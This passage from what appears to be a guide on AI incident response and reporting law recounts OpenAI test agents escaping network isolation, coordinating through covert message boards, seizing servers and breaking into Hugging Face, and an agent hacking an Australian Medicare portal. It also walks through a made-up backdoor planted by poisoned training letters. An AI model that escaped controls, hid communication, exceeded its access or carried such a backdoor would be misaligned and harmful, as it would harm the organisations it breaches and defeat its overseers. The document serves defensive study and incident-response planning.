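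Responders also need tools that can analyse malicious material. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attackers' activity with commercial models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines. Analysing more than 17,000 events took hours instead of the usual days, and the company did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside its systems.

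Hugging Face recommends choosing and vetting such a model before an incident. This is good advice for a company with plenty of hardware, but a small software firm may do better to line up an outside specialist, or to ask its provider in advance for an account with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this less restricted access only after the break-in.

### Detecting and classifying

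Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the company discovered the break-in by connecting several of these alerts. Other AI incidents begin as complaints about quality. One faulty model might lead to a support ticket at the hospital, a drift alarm at the software firm and no alert at the platform operator, so all three need a shared place to report problems.

An investigator can often repeat the steps of an ordinary attack and see the same result, but a model's answers vary. If a fault appears with probability *p* each time, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

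n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a 95% chance of reproducing a fault at least once, an engineer needs 29 attempts if it appears 10% of the time and 299 if it appears 1% of the time. An engineer who closes a ticket after two good outputs has little evidence that the fault is absent. The attempts should use the same release, settings and hardware as the original request, since some faults depend on all three.

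Responders should classify an incident by its possible effects, because they rarely know the cause at the start. The discharge assistant might have three levels:

| Level | What is happening | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients could be harmed, data is leaving, or an agent is acting outside its limits | Page people at any hour and stop the activity first |
| 2 | Drafts are faulty, but checks reliably hold them back | Investigate within an hour |
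| 3 | Drafts contain odd wording with no clinical effect | Investigate the next working day |

If responders can't decide between two levels, they should choose the more serious one and lower it later.

### Saving the evidence

Engineers should save evidence before they change anything, as long as this takes minutes rather than hours. They need the exact requests and answers, the full release number, the sampling settings, the filter's decisions and the log of which model file each server loaded. They should also suspend automatic deletion of the relevant records. Signed model files let responders quickly rule out a swapped file. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025) announced guidance on signing alongside CoSAI's response framework.

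The logs contain private text, including patients' notes at the hospital, so the firm should encrypt the saved copy, give access to a few named investigators and record each time someone opens it. Firms usually remove names before sharing such logs, but if a clinic's name triggers a backdoor, the redacted copy won't reproduce the fault. The firm should keep the original and test any redacted copy to see whether the problem still appears.

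No single organization has all the evidence. The hospital has the patient records, the software firm has the drafts and training letters, the operator has the server logs, and the model provider knows how it trained the base model. Their contracts should say how long each one keeps its records, perhaps 90 days, and how quickly it must hand them over, perhaps within 24 hours. All of them should record times in UTC so that investigators can combine the logs.

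The Hugging Face evidence was also scattered. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, explains that Hugging Face reconstructed events from its own logs and from agent logs on an outside machine. A security company also found two public repositories that the agents had used for storage and retrieved 510 of the 544 files in them. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes SAFE, a proposed scheme under which companies would preserve detailed records of such incidents. More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, support it.

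### Choosing how to contain it

These are rough estimates for a platform that has prepared each option:

| Action | Time to take effect | Damage to customers | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a pattern in requests or answers | Minutes | Some harmless requests fail | Attackers can reword the request; the model is unchanged |
| Withdraw a tool | Minutes | One feature stops | The model can still write harmful text or misuse its other tools |
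| Suspend accounts | Minutes | Those customers lose all service, including innocent users who share an account | Attackers can open new accounts |
| Freeze fine-tuning | Minutes | Updates arrive late | Models already in service are unaffected |
| Roll back | Minutes if the old release is loaded, otherwise up to a day | Customers lose recent improvements | The old release may have the same fault |
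| Shut the endpoint | Minutes | Everything stops | Stolen data is still gone, and the fault returns with the service |

Engineers can combine these actions. Freezing fine-tuning doesn't help current patients, but it takes little effort and stops anyone from building a new model on a bad one. Blocking a pattern is often the quickest way to stop a known attack, so responders can easily mistake it for a permanent fix.

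### Removing the cause and recovering

Engineers have to change one possible cause at a time and see whether the model's behaviour changes, because a model has no faulty line of code to find. If the possible cause is in the training data, testing it may mean training the model again.

Responders also have to deal with anything else the faulty model or the attacker affected, including quantized copies of the model, other models built from it, cached answers, and stolen passwords and signing keys. If they never find the cause, they can still return to an older release that passes its tests, but the suspect model should stay out of service permanently.

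Afterwards, the parties should add the requests that revealed the fault to their regular tests and review what slowed their response. The review should include warnings that people saw and dismissed, of which OpenAI's account contains several.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face responded

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off. They were supposed to have no internet access. This timeline combines both companies' accounts, with times in UTC:

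| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | |
| June 27 | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
| July 5–6 | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal software server, save its storage and rebuild it | |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume | |
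| July 11–13 | | Agents break into production systems; the security team cuts them off |
| July 16 | | Discloses the break-in without knowing which model was behind it |
| July 17 | Asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data | |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert | |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests | |
| July 20 | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
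| July 21 | Announces that its models were responsible | |
| July 23–29 | Shuts down the main model's family; finds one more copy on July 29 | Publishes a technical timeline on July 27 |
| August 26 | Publishes its technical report | |

Two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board before July 5, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about it or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised server. Their team revoked credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 on July 6. This repaired the server but didn't change the agents' behaviour, and they reached the internet again by another route at 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours later.

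Saving the evidence helped trace the attack. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face recognised both that account and the name of OpenAI's server from its own investigation. The companies identified the source only when they compared these details. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its role while asking Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. If OpenAI had asked on July 17 whether its own systems could be the source, the two companies might have made the connection three days earlier.

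Responders were slow to contain the incident on July 19, and began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of the machine that hosted the software server. These agents came from a different model than the earlier ones, and they regained administrator access with a signing key that the earlier agents had left in storage. Overnight, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. They later blocked the test completely, cut network access and began rebuilding the affected systems.

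Shutting down the main model took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole model family by July 23, but found another copy in use six days later. An up-to-date lineage table would have made that copy easier to find.

Hugging Face's containment ended the intrusion in its own systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' last recorded action at 14:14 on July 13, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face then closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones page someone within minutes, any day of the week.

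In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. New monitors read the models' written reasoning and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. For the most severe alerts, responders are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On July 19, that rule would have stopped the tests by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

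The rule's effect depends on what counts as a false alert. On June 27, staff correctly traced the alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. They could make the same decision under the new rule if they treated hacking as normal for a hacking test. OpenAI's plan to define which behaviours require escalation, such as attempts to get around a boundary, is therefore at least as important as the deadline.

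OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the result doesn't show how well they would detect a different one.

Outside scrutiny of the response is limited. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period excludes the early warnings and everything OpenAI did after the alert on July 19, so the public record of both comes mainly from OpenAI. Still, OpenAI's report was frank enough for IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response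 Failure* (2026) to use it as the basis for calling the breach a failure of incident response.

### A suspected backdoor, hour by hour

In this invented exercise, most of the hospital group uses the 4-bit copy of Discharge 1.1. One hospital with ten clinics is trying Discharge 1.2. Nine of the clinics have used 1.2 for six days, and the tenth switched at 08:00 on Tuesday.

**10:00.** The tenth clinic has produced 50 drafts, and the software that compares medicines with patients' records has held back five. All five omit a blood thinner. The clinic normally has one omission every five days, so this is very unlikely to be chance. The firm's on-call engineer declares a level 1 incident because the software can't catch errors elsewhere in a letter.

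**10:05.** The engineer saves the requests, drafts, settings and server logs, calls the hospital, and freezes all fine-tuning so that nobody builds on 1.2.

**10:10.** Nobody knows the cause yet, but the engineer has to decide whether to roll back. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the new release is to blame, the clinic is getting 2.5 faulty drafts an hour, and finding the cause will take six hours:

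Faulty drafts avoided by rolling back: 0.5 × 2.5 × 6 = 7.5

Discharge 1.2 is slightly better in general, with serious errors in 1.9% of drafts, compared with 2% for 1.1. The ten clinics will write 1,500 drafts in six hours, so going back to 1.1 would add about 1.5 serious errors. The engineer rolls back all ten clinics, which takes a few minutes because 1.1 is already running elsewhere. If 1.1 had not been ready, or had failed that morning's tests, it would have been better to switch off the assistant at the tenth clinic.

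**11:00.** On an isolated machine, engineers run the five saved requests 20 times each under different conditions:

| Model and input | Drafts without the blood thinner, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1.2, original requests | 64 |
| 1.2, output filter switched off | 61 |
| 1.2, another clinic's name | 0 |
| 1.1 (4-bit), original requests | 0 |

The approved model, version 1.2, seems to react to the clinic's name. The filter isn't the cause. Hidden instructions in the notes are unlikely, because the same notes produce good letters under another clinic's name. Nobody swapped the model file, since the machines loaded the signed copy according to the server logs. Version 1.1 had no omissions in 100 drafts, but its fault rate could still be about 3%, so clinicians at the tenth clinic read every letter for now.

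**12:15.** The lineage table shows that 1.2 came from 1.1 and 5,000 newer letters, and that no other model came from 1.2. Since 1.1 seems sound, the search narrows from 65,000 letters to 5,000. The tenth clinic contributed 61 of these, compared with an average of 25 per clinic. Two clinicians check those 61 against the patients' records, which takes about an hour and a half.

**13:50.** They find 36 letters that omit a blood thinner listed in the record. The firm had checked its original 60,000 letters this way but skipped the check on the newer ones to meet a deadline.

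**14:00.** All 36 letters arrived in one batch, signed with one engineer's key. Either the engineer altered them or someone else had the key, so the firm revokes the key and asks the operator for login records. It also searches for everything else signed with that key and finds a batch of 2,000 referrals queued for training the referral sorter, which it blocks. The search also turns up version 2 of the original letters, which puts 1.1 under suspicion again. The hashes of individual letters show that version 2 differs from version 1 only by the 412 duplicates the firm removed, so the letters in 1.1 are the ones the firm checked against patients' records.

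**15:00.** Clinicians start rereading the 45 letters the clinic sent that morning, which will take one person a little over two hours. Discharge 1.2 also wrote 10,800 letters at the other nine clinics. Rereading all of those would take 540 hours, so clinicians begin with the letters for patients who take blood thinners. The hospital's lawyers work out whom it must notify.

The firm trains two new models from 1.1 instead of trying to remove the backdoor from 1.2. It trains one on all 5,000 letters and the other on the same set without the 36. Each takes about 16 chip-hours. If only the model trained on all the letters omits blood thinners at the tenth clinic, the 36 letters are almost certainly the cause.

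The firm then screens the remaining letters and trains Discharge 1.3 on those that pass. Before the new model goes into service, the firm and the hospital should agree that:

1. The retraining experiment explains the fault.
2. The firm knows how the letters got in and has closed that route.
3. The new model omits no blood thinners in 300 drafts from the saved requests, which puts the fault rate below about 1%.
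4. It passes the test with invented patients under every clinic's name.
5. It goes through the normal staged release from the beginning.

The second condition could take the longest to meet, but without it the next batch of letters might be poisoned too. The clinics can keep using 1.1 in the meantime, so there is no reason to hurry.

If the doctored letters had been among the original 60,000, the firm would have had no safe version to roll back to, because Discharge 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 were all trained on that set. Writing 40,000 letters a day by hand, at ten minutes each, would take more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts. The firm should keep a fallback that was never trained on the letters, such as the base model with detailed instructions, and test it regularly. A model from another provider would also protect against a backdoor in the base model.

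### Practising the response

This case can serve as a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions as an organiser reveals the facts. The hospital, the software firm, the platform operator and the model provider should all take part. In a second round, the organiser can change the scenario so that the doctored letters were already in the original dataset, and see whether anyone notices that rolling back no longer helps.

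A technical drill tests whether the controls work. An engineer could fine-tune a copy of the assistant to write "blue heron" whenever an invented clinic's name appears, and run it on a test system with invented patients. The response team knows only that some drafts look odd. The organiser records how long the team takes to do each of these:

| Task | Target |
|---|---|
| Reach someone with authority to stop the release | 5 minutes |
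| Save the evidence and roll back | 15 minutes |
| List every model trained on a given file | 15 minutes |
| Obtain the operator's log of loaded model files | 4 hours |
| Identify the trigger | One working day |

The firm should sign the drill model with a test key that its live servers reject, and delete the model afterwards.

Some drills should start without warning, at an inconvenient time. OpenAI's alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on a Saturday or Sunday, and most of the break-in at Hugging Face took place over a weekend.

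## Notifying customers and authorities after an incident

In the backdoor exercise, the hospital's lawyers have to decide whom to notify while engineers are still looking for the cause. Several laws may apply, each with its own conditions for when notice is required, and the first report could be due the next morning.

### Who has to tell whom

Some notification laws deal with AI, while others deal with personal data, cybersecurity or a single industry. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the deadlines in the US state laws. Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how many days that means. *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the code.

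Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data for the controller. In the discharge letter example, the hospital group is the controller, and the software firm and platform operator are processors.

| Rule | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk tells the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
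| EU code of practice | Providers that signed it tell the same authorities | Their model led to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death, or other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days respectively | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system tells the national market surveillance authority | Serious incident with a likely link to the system | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, with the other high-risk duties |
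| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Processor tells controller; controller tells the data protection authority and, if the risk is high, the people affected | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours for the authority; without undue delay for the others | Since 2018 |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Hospitals, cloud companies and other covered organisations tell a national cybersecurity body | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72, final report a month later | Through national laws |
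| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model tells the state | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model tells the state | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Supplier tells the hospital; hospital tells patients and the federal health department | Breach of unsecured health information | At most 60 days; small breaches go to the department once a year | In force |
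| US bank incident rule | Bank tells its federal regulator; service provider tells the bank | Incident that seriously disrupts banking services, or is likely to | 36 hours for the bank; as soon as possible for the provider | Since 2022 |

An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour reporting limit. Lawmakers keep revising these rules, so a response plan should name someone to check the current text. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

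The AI laws in the table place their duties on companies that develop models or high-risk systems. An operator that only hosts other companies' models still has duties under the data protection, cybersecurity and industry rules. But if a model is faulty without leaking data or disrupting service, the operator's customers depend on their contracts for notice.

### The Medicare portal breach

Australia's Medicare case shows what can happen when no notification deadline clearly applies. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and texts released in parliament, reports that OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. The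 breach happened early on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in the US.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, at least 29 days later and nearly 83 days after the breach. The email reported a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia staff began dealing with it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Services Australia was also slow, but OpenAI's delay was much longer. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

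On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as calling the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted more facts before contacting anyone, but now thought it better to give partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

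If the EU code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches had applied from August 12, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 17, which was 24 days before the email. That report would have gone to the AI Office. The code has no matching deadline for telling the victim, so OpenAI could have met the five-day limit without informing Services Australia.

The government commissioned a separate rapid review from its own agencies, and on November 10 it accepted all 18 recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report rogue models immediately. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". UA.News' *Australia to consider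 mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays the Guardian's coverage, also says "consider".

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it quickly. The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. It has not published the review's findings, so outsiders can't see what the agencies concluded about their own part in the delay.

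### When a company becomes aware

Most deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, but the rules define awareness differently. Under the code of practice, the clock starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. European data protection authorities allow a short investigation first, and consider a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. HIPAA also starts the clock if the organisation would have known about the breach had it exercised reasonable diligence. The US bank rule is more lenient, because its 36 hours begin only when the bank determines that the incident is serious enough to report.

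These differences matter because evidence of an AI incident can sit in logs for months before anyone reads it. In the week before the October hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A rule that applies only once a company knows of an incident favours companies that don't look for them. HIPAA's reasonable diligence standard is better in this respect, although nobody has settled how much searching it would require of an AI developer.

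The company must also keep the evidence. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that by the time a provider becomes aware of an incident, the early signs are often scattered and easily overwritten. The European Commission therefore considers it essential to track relevant information continuously. Signatories of the code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

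The software firm can avoid most disputes about when it became aware of an incident by recording when anyone first suspected one and counting the reporting deadline from then. It doesn't need to know the cause before it reports. Under the code, the initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, and the response so far, and the provider notes anything it doesn't yet know. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks. The root cause analysis isn't due until the final report, which the provider must submit within 60 days after resolving the incident.

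### Whether a wrong output counts

Under the AI Act, a faulty draft from an AI assistant is a serious incident only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a clinician notices that a letter omits a blood thinner and corrects it, the error is a near miss. If the omission leaves the patient without the drug and they have a stroke, it is probably a serious incident. The definition includes indirect harm, so the assistant's error can still count even if a clinician signed the letter.

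Cyberattacks by agents don't fit this definition well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta point out that OpenAI may not have had to report at all, because the European Commission guidelines that count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents aren't binding.

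Definitions of an incident can also exclude backdoors. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the guidance treats actions caused by prompt injection or a backdoored model as instructed, so they don't count as what the guidance calls control incidents. That distinction may help a developer who wants to know whether a model acted on its own, but a victim needs the same warning in either case.

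GovAI recommends that reporting laws also cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would have covered the Medicare breach, but a near-miss rule needs a threshold. At the hospital group, the assistant omits a medicine in about 40 drafts a day. If the software firm had to report each one, it would send about 14,600 reports a year, and a regulator would struggle to pick out the omissions caused by the backdoor. It would be more useful to report a new cause or an unexplained cluster, such as the five omissions that revealed the backdoor.

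### Harm that only the customer sees

The platform operator sees requests and answers, but not what happens to the patient afterwards. The code tells model providers to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to give customers, users and other third parties a direct way to report them. News searches are unlikely to reveal errors in discharge letters, since journalists rarely hear about a single medication error. Even an outside organisation that receives a harmful output may not recognise its source. TechRadar's article cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police and that went undetected for 72 days.

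The operator therefore needs its customers to report harm, and the contracts should say when. For the hospital group, the notification clauses might be:

| From | To | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Software firm | Patient harm or a near miss that may involve a draft | Same day |
| Software firm | Hospital group | Level 1 incident | Phone call in 1 hour; written notice in 24 |
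| Software firm | Platform operator and model provider | A fault that may come from their part of the system | 24 hours |
| Platform operator | Software firm | Suspected access to the firm's files, or a wrong model in service | 24 hours |

The deadline in each notification clause should run from when the party first suspects an incident. If the operator and the firm each took 72 hours to pass on a warning, the hospital would hear after six days, and its data protection authority might not hear until the ninth day. The hospital might still meet its GDPR deadline, because its 72 hours would normally start when the firm told it.

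A report should include the request number, so the operator can find the exchange without asking for the patient's name. The contract should let each party pass the notice on to regulators and affected suppliers despite any confidentiality clause. It can also state that sending a notice isn't an admission of fault, which makes it easier for a company's lawyers to approve an early, incomplete warning.

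When the operator confirms a fault in a shared model, it should tell every customer that used the affected release, because some may have the problem without having noticed it.

### Victims without a contract

Contract clauses don't protect an outsider such as Services Australia, which had no part in the evaluation that led to the breach. According to TechRadar, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October. About half of the cases reached an outside party.

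Data protection law sometimes requires a company to inform people whose data it has exposed, but not when an AI agent breaks out and reads only program files and statistics. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. The main US computer crime law is also hard to apply because it requires intentional access. Depending on the country, a victim might be able to sue for negligence, but a lawsuit months later would help the victim less than a warning.

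A responsible operator should warn the victim anyway. The notice should give the times in UTC, the network addresses the agent used, what it read and changed, and whether anyone still has access. OpenAI's email described what the agent had read and mentioned a small test file it had created on the server. The main problems were when the email was sent and where it went. If nobody acknowledges an email within, say, four hours, the sender should phone the victim and contact the national cybersecurity agency. With those steps, someone at Services Australia could have seen the warning about 31 hours sooner.

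Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and use all the right channels. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. But its promise is voluntary, and other developers have also been slow. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests by an outside laboratory. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

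### Sharing reports beyond the people affected

Incident reports can prevent harm elsewhere if other operators see them. If another hospital's supplier also skips the check on new training letters, that hospital could find the problem by reading about the first hospital's backdoor, before its own patients receive faulty drafts. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, one of the better combined results in their agenda.

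Existing reporting systems have done little to reveal recent incidents. GovAI notes that the public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and their victims. Public databases also seem far from complete. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026), published the day before OpenAI's hearing, reported that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database listed 30 incidents since 2022. That figure can't be directly compared with OpenAI's 100 notifications, because one incident can affect several organisations, but the gap suggests that many incidents never reach the database.

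Companies' lawyers have good reasons to resist wider sharing. A frank report can become evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution, and Australia's review has proposed an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early, candid reports. This is worth trying if the protection covers only prompt reports and leaves victims free to claim compensation. Without those limits, a company could cause serious harm and then avoid liability by reporting it late.

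Reports can also help attackers. OpenAI explained in its email that the Medicare portal would carry out instructions from someone without an account or password. Publishing that before Services Australia had fixed the portal would have encouraged others to try it. The operator can send full technical details to the victim first, give the authorities what they need to warn others, and publish a fuller account after the flaw is fixed. The published version can leave out working attack code and still explain why the controls failed.

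A more practical objection is that reporting duties overlap, so a small firm may have to fill in several forms during its busiest week. Common formats would help. The European Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents with general-purpose models (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*). In draft guidance on high-risk systems, it also said it wanted to align AI Act reporting with a common framework from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries (European Commission, 2025). Until regulators accept one form, the software firm can keep a single dated record of the facts and copy from it into each report.

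The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in UK AI regulation.

### The clock for the hospital backdoor

Suppose the hospital group is in an EU country and has to follow NIS2. The engineer declared a level 1 incident at 10:00 on Tuesday, and clinicians found the doctored letters at 13:50. The hospital's lawyers could argue that the legal deadlines run from 13:50, because until then the fault might have been an ordinary error. Counting from 10:00 avoids that argument and makes each deadline less than four hours earlier.

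| Time | What the parties know | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:05 | Five drafts omit a blood thinner | The firm phones the hospital |
| Tuesday 14:00 | Someone altered 36 training letters, and one engineer's key signed them | The firm notifies the platform operator and model provider, and asks the operator for login records |
| Tuesday 16:30 | One letter already sent lists the blood thinner but tells the patient to stop taking it | The hospital phones the patient immediately |
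| Wednesday 10:00 | Nobody knows who used the key | The hospital's early warning to the cybersecurity body is due |
| Wednesday 14:00 | The login records are due from the operator | The hospital checks whether an intruder could have copied patients' letters |
| Friday 10:00 | The retraining experiment may have confirmed the cause | The hospital's data protection notice and fuller cybersecurity report are due |

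The regulators' timetable doesn't include calling the patient, but that call is the most urgent notification. If she hasn't missed a dose, the letter counts as a near miss. If she has already had a stroke, the hospital must treat the case as serious harm and tell her family what it knows.

The hospital should send the data protection notice even though the altered letters were only training copies. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes unlawful alteration of personal data, and whoever used the key may have read other letters too. The hospital can't yet show that a risk to patients is unlikely. If it finds from the login records that someone copied the 5,000 newer letters, it will probably have to tell the patients they concern as well, without waiting for Friday.

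Article 73 wouldn't apply yet, and might never apply if the assistant isn't high-risk. If it did apply and the hospital told the firm about the stroke on Tuesday, the firm's report would be due by Wednesday two weeks later. If the patient died, the deadline would be Friday of the following week. The base model's provider would have a separate deadline under the code if its model contributed to the harm. So far, the evidence suggests that the 36 letters caused the harm, not the base model, but the provider needs the firm's notice to judge that for itself.

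The hospital may still not know by Friday who altered the letters, but it should file on time, mark each fact as confirmed, suspected or unknown, and give a date for the next update. The GDPR allows a controller to supply the information in stages.
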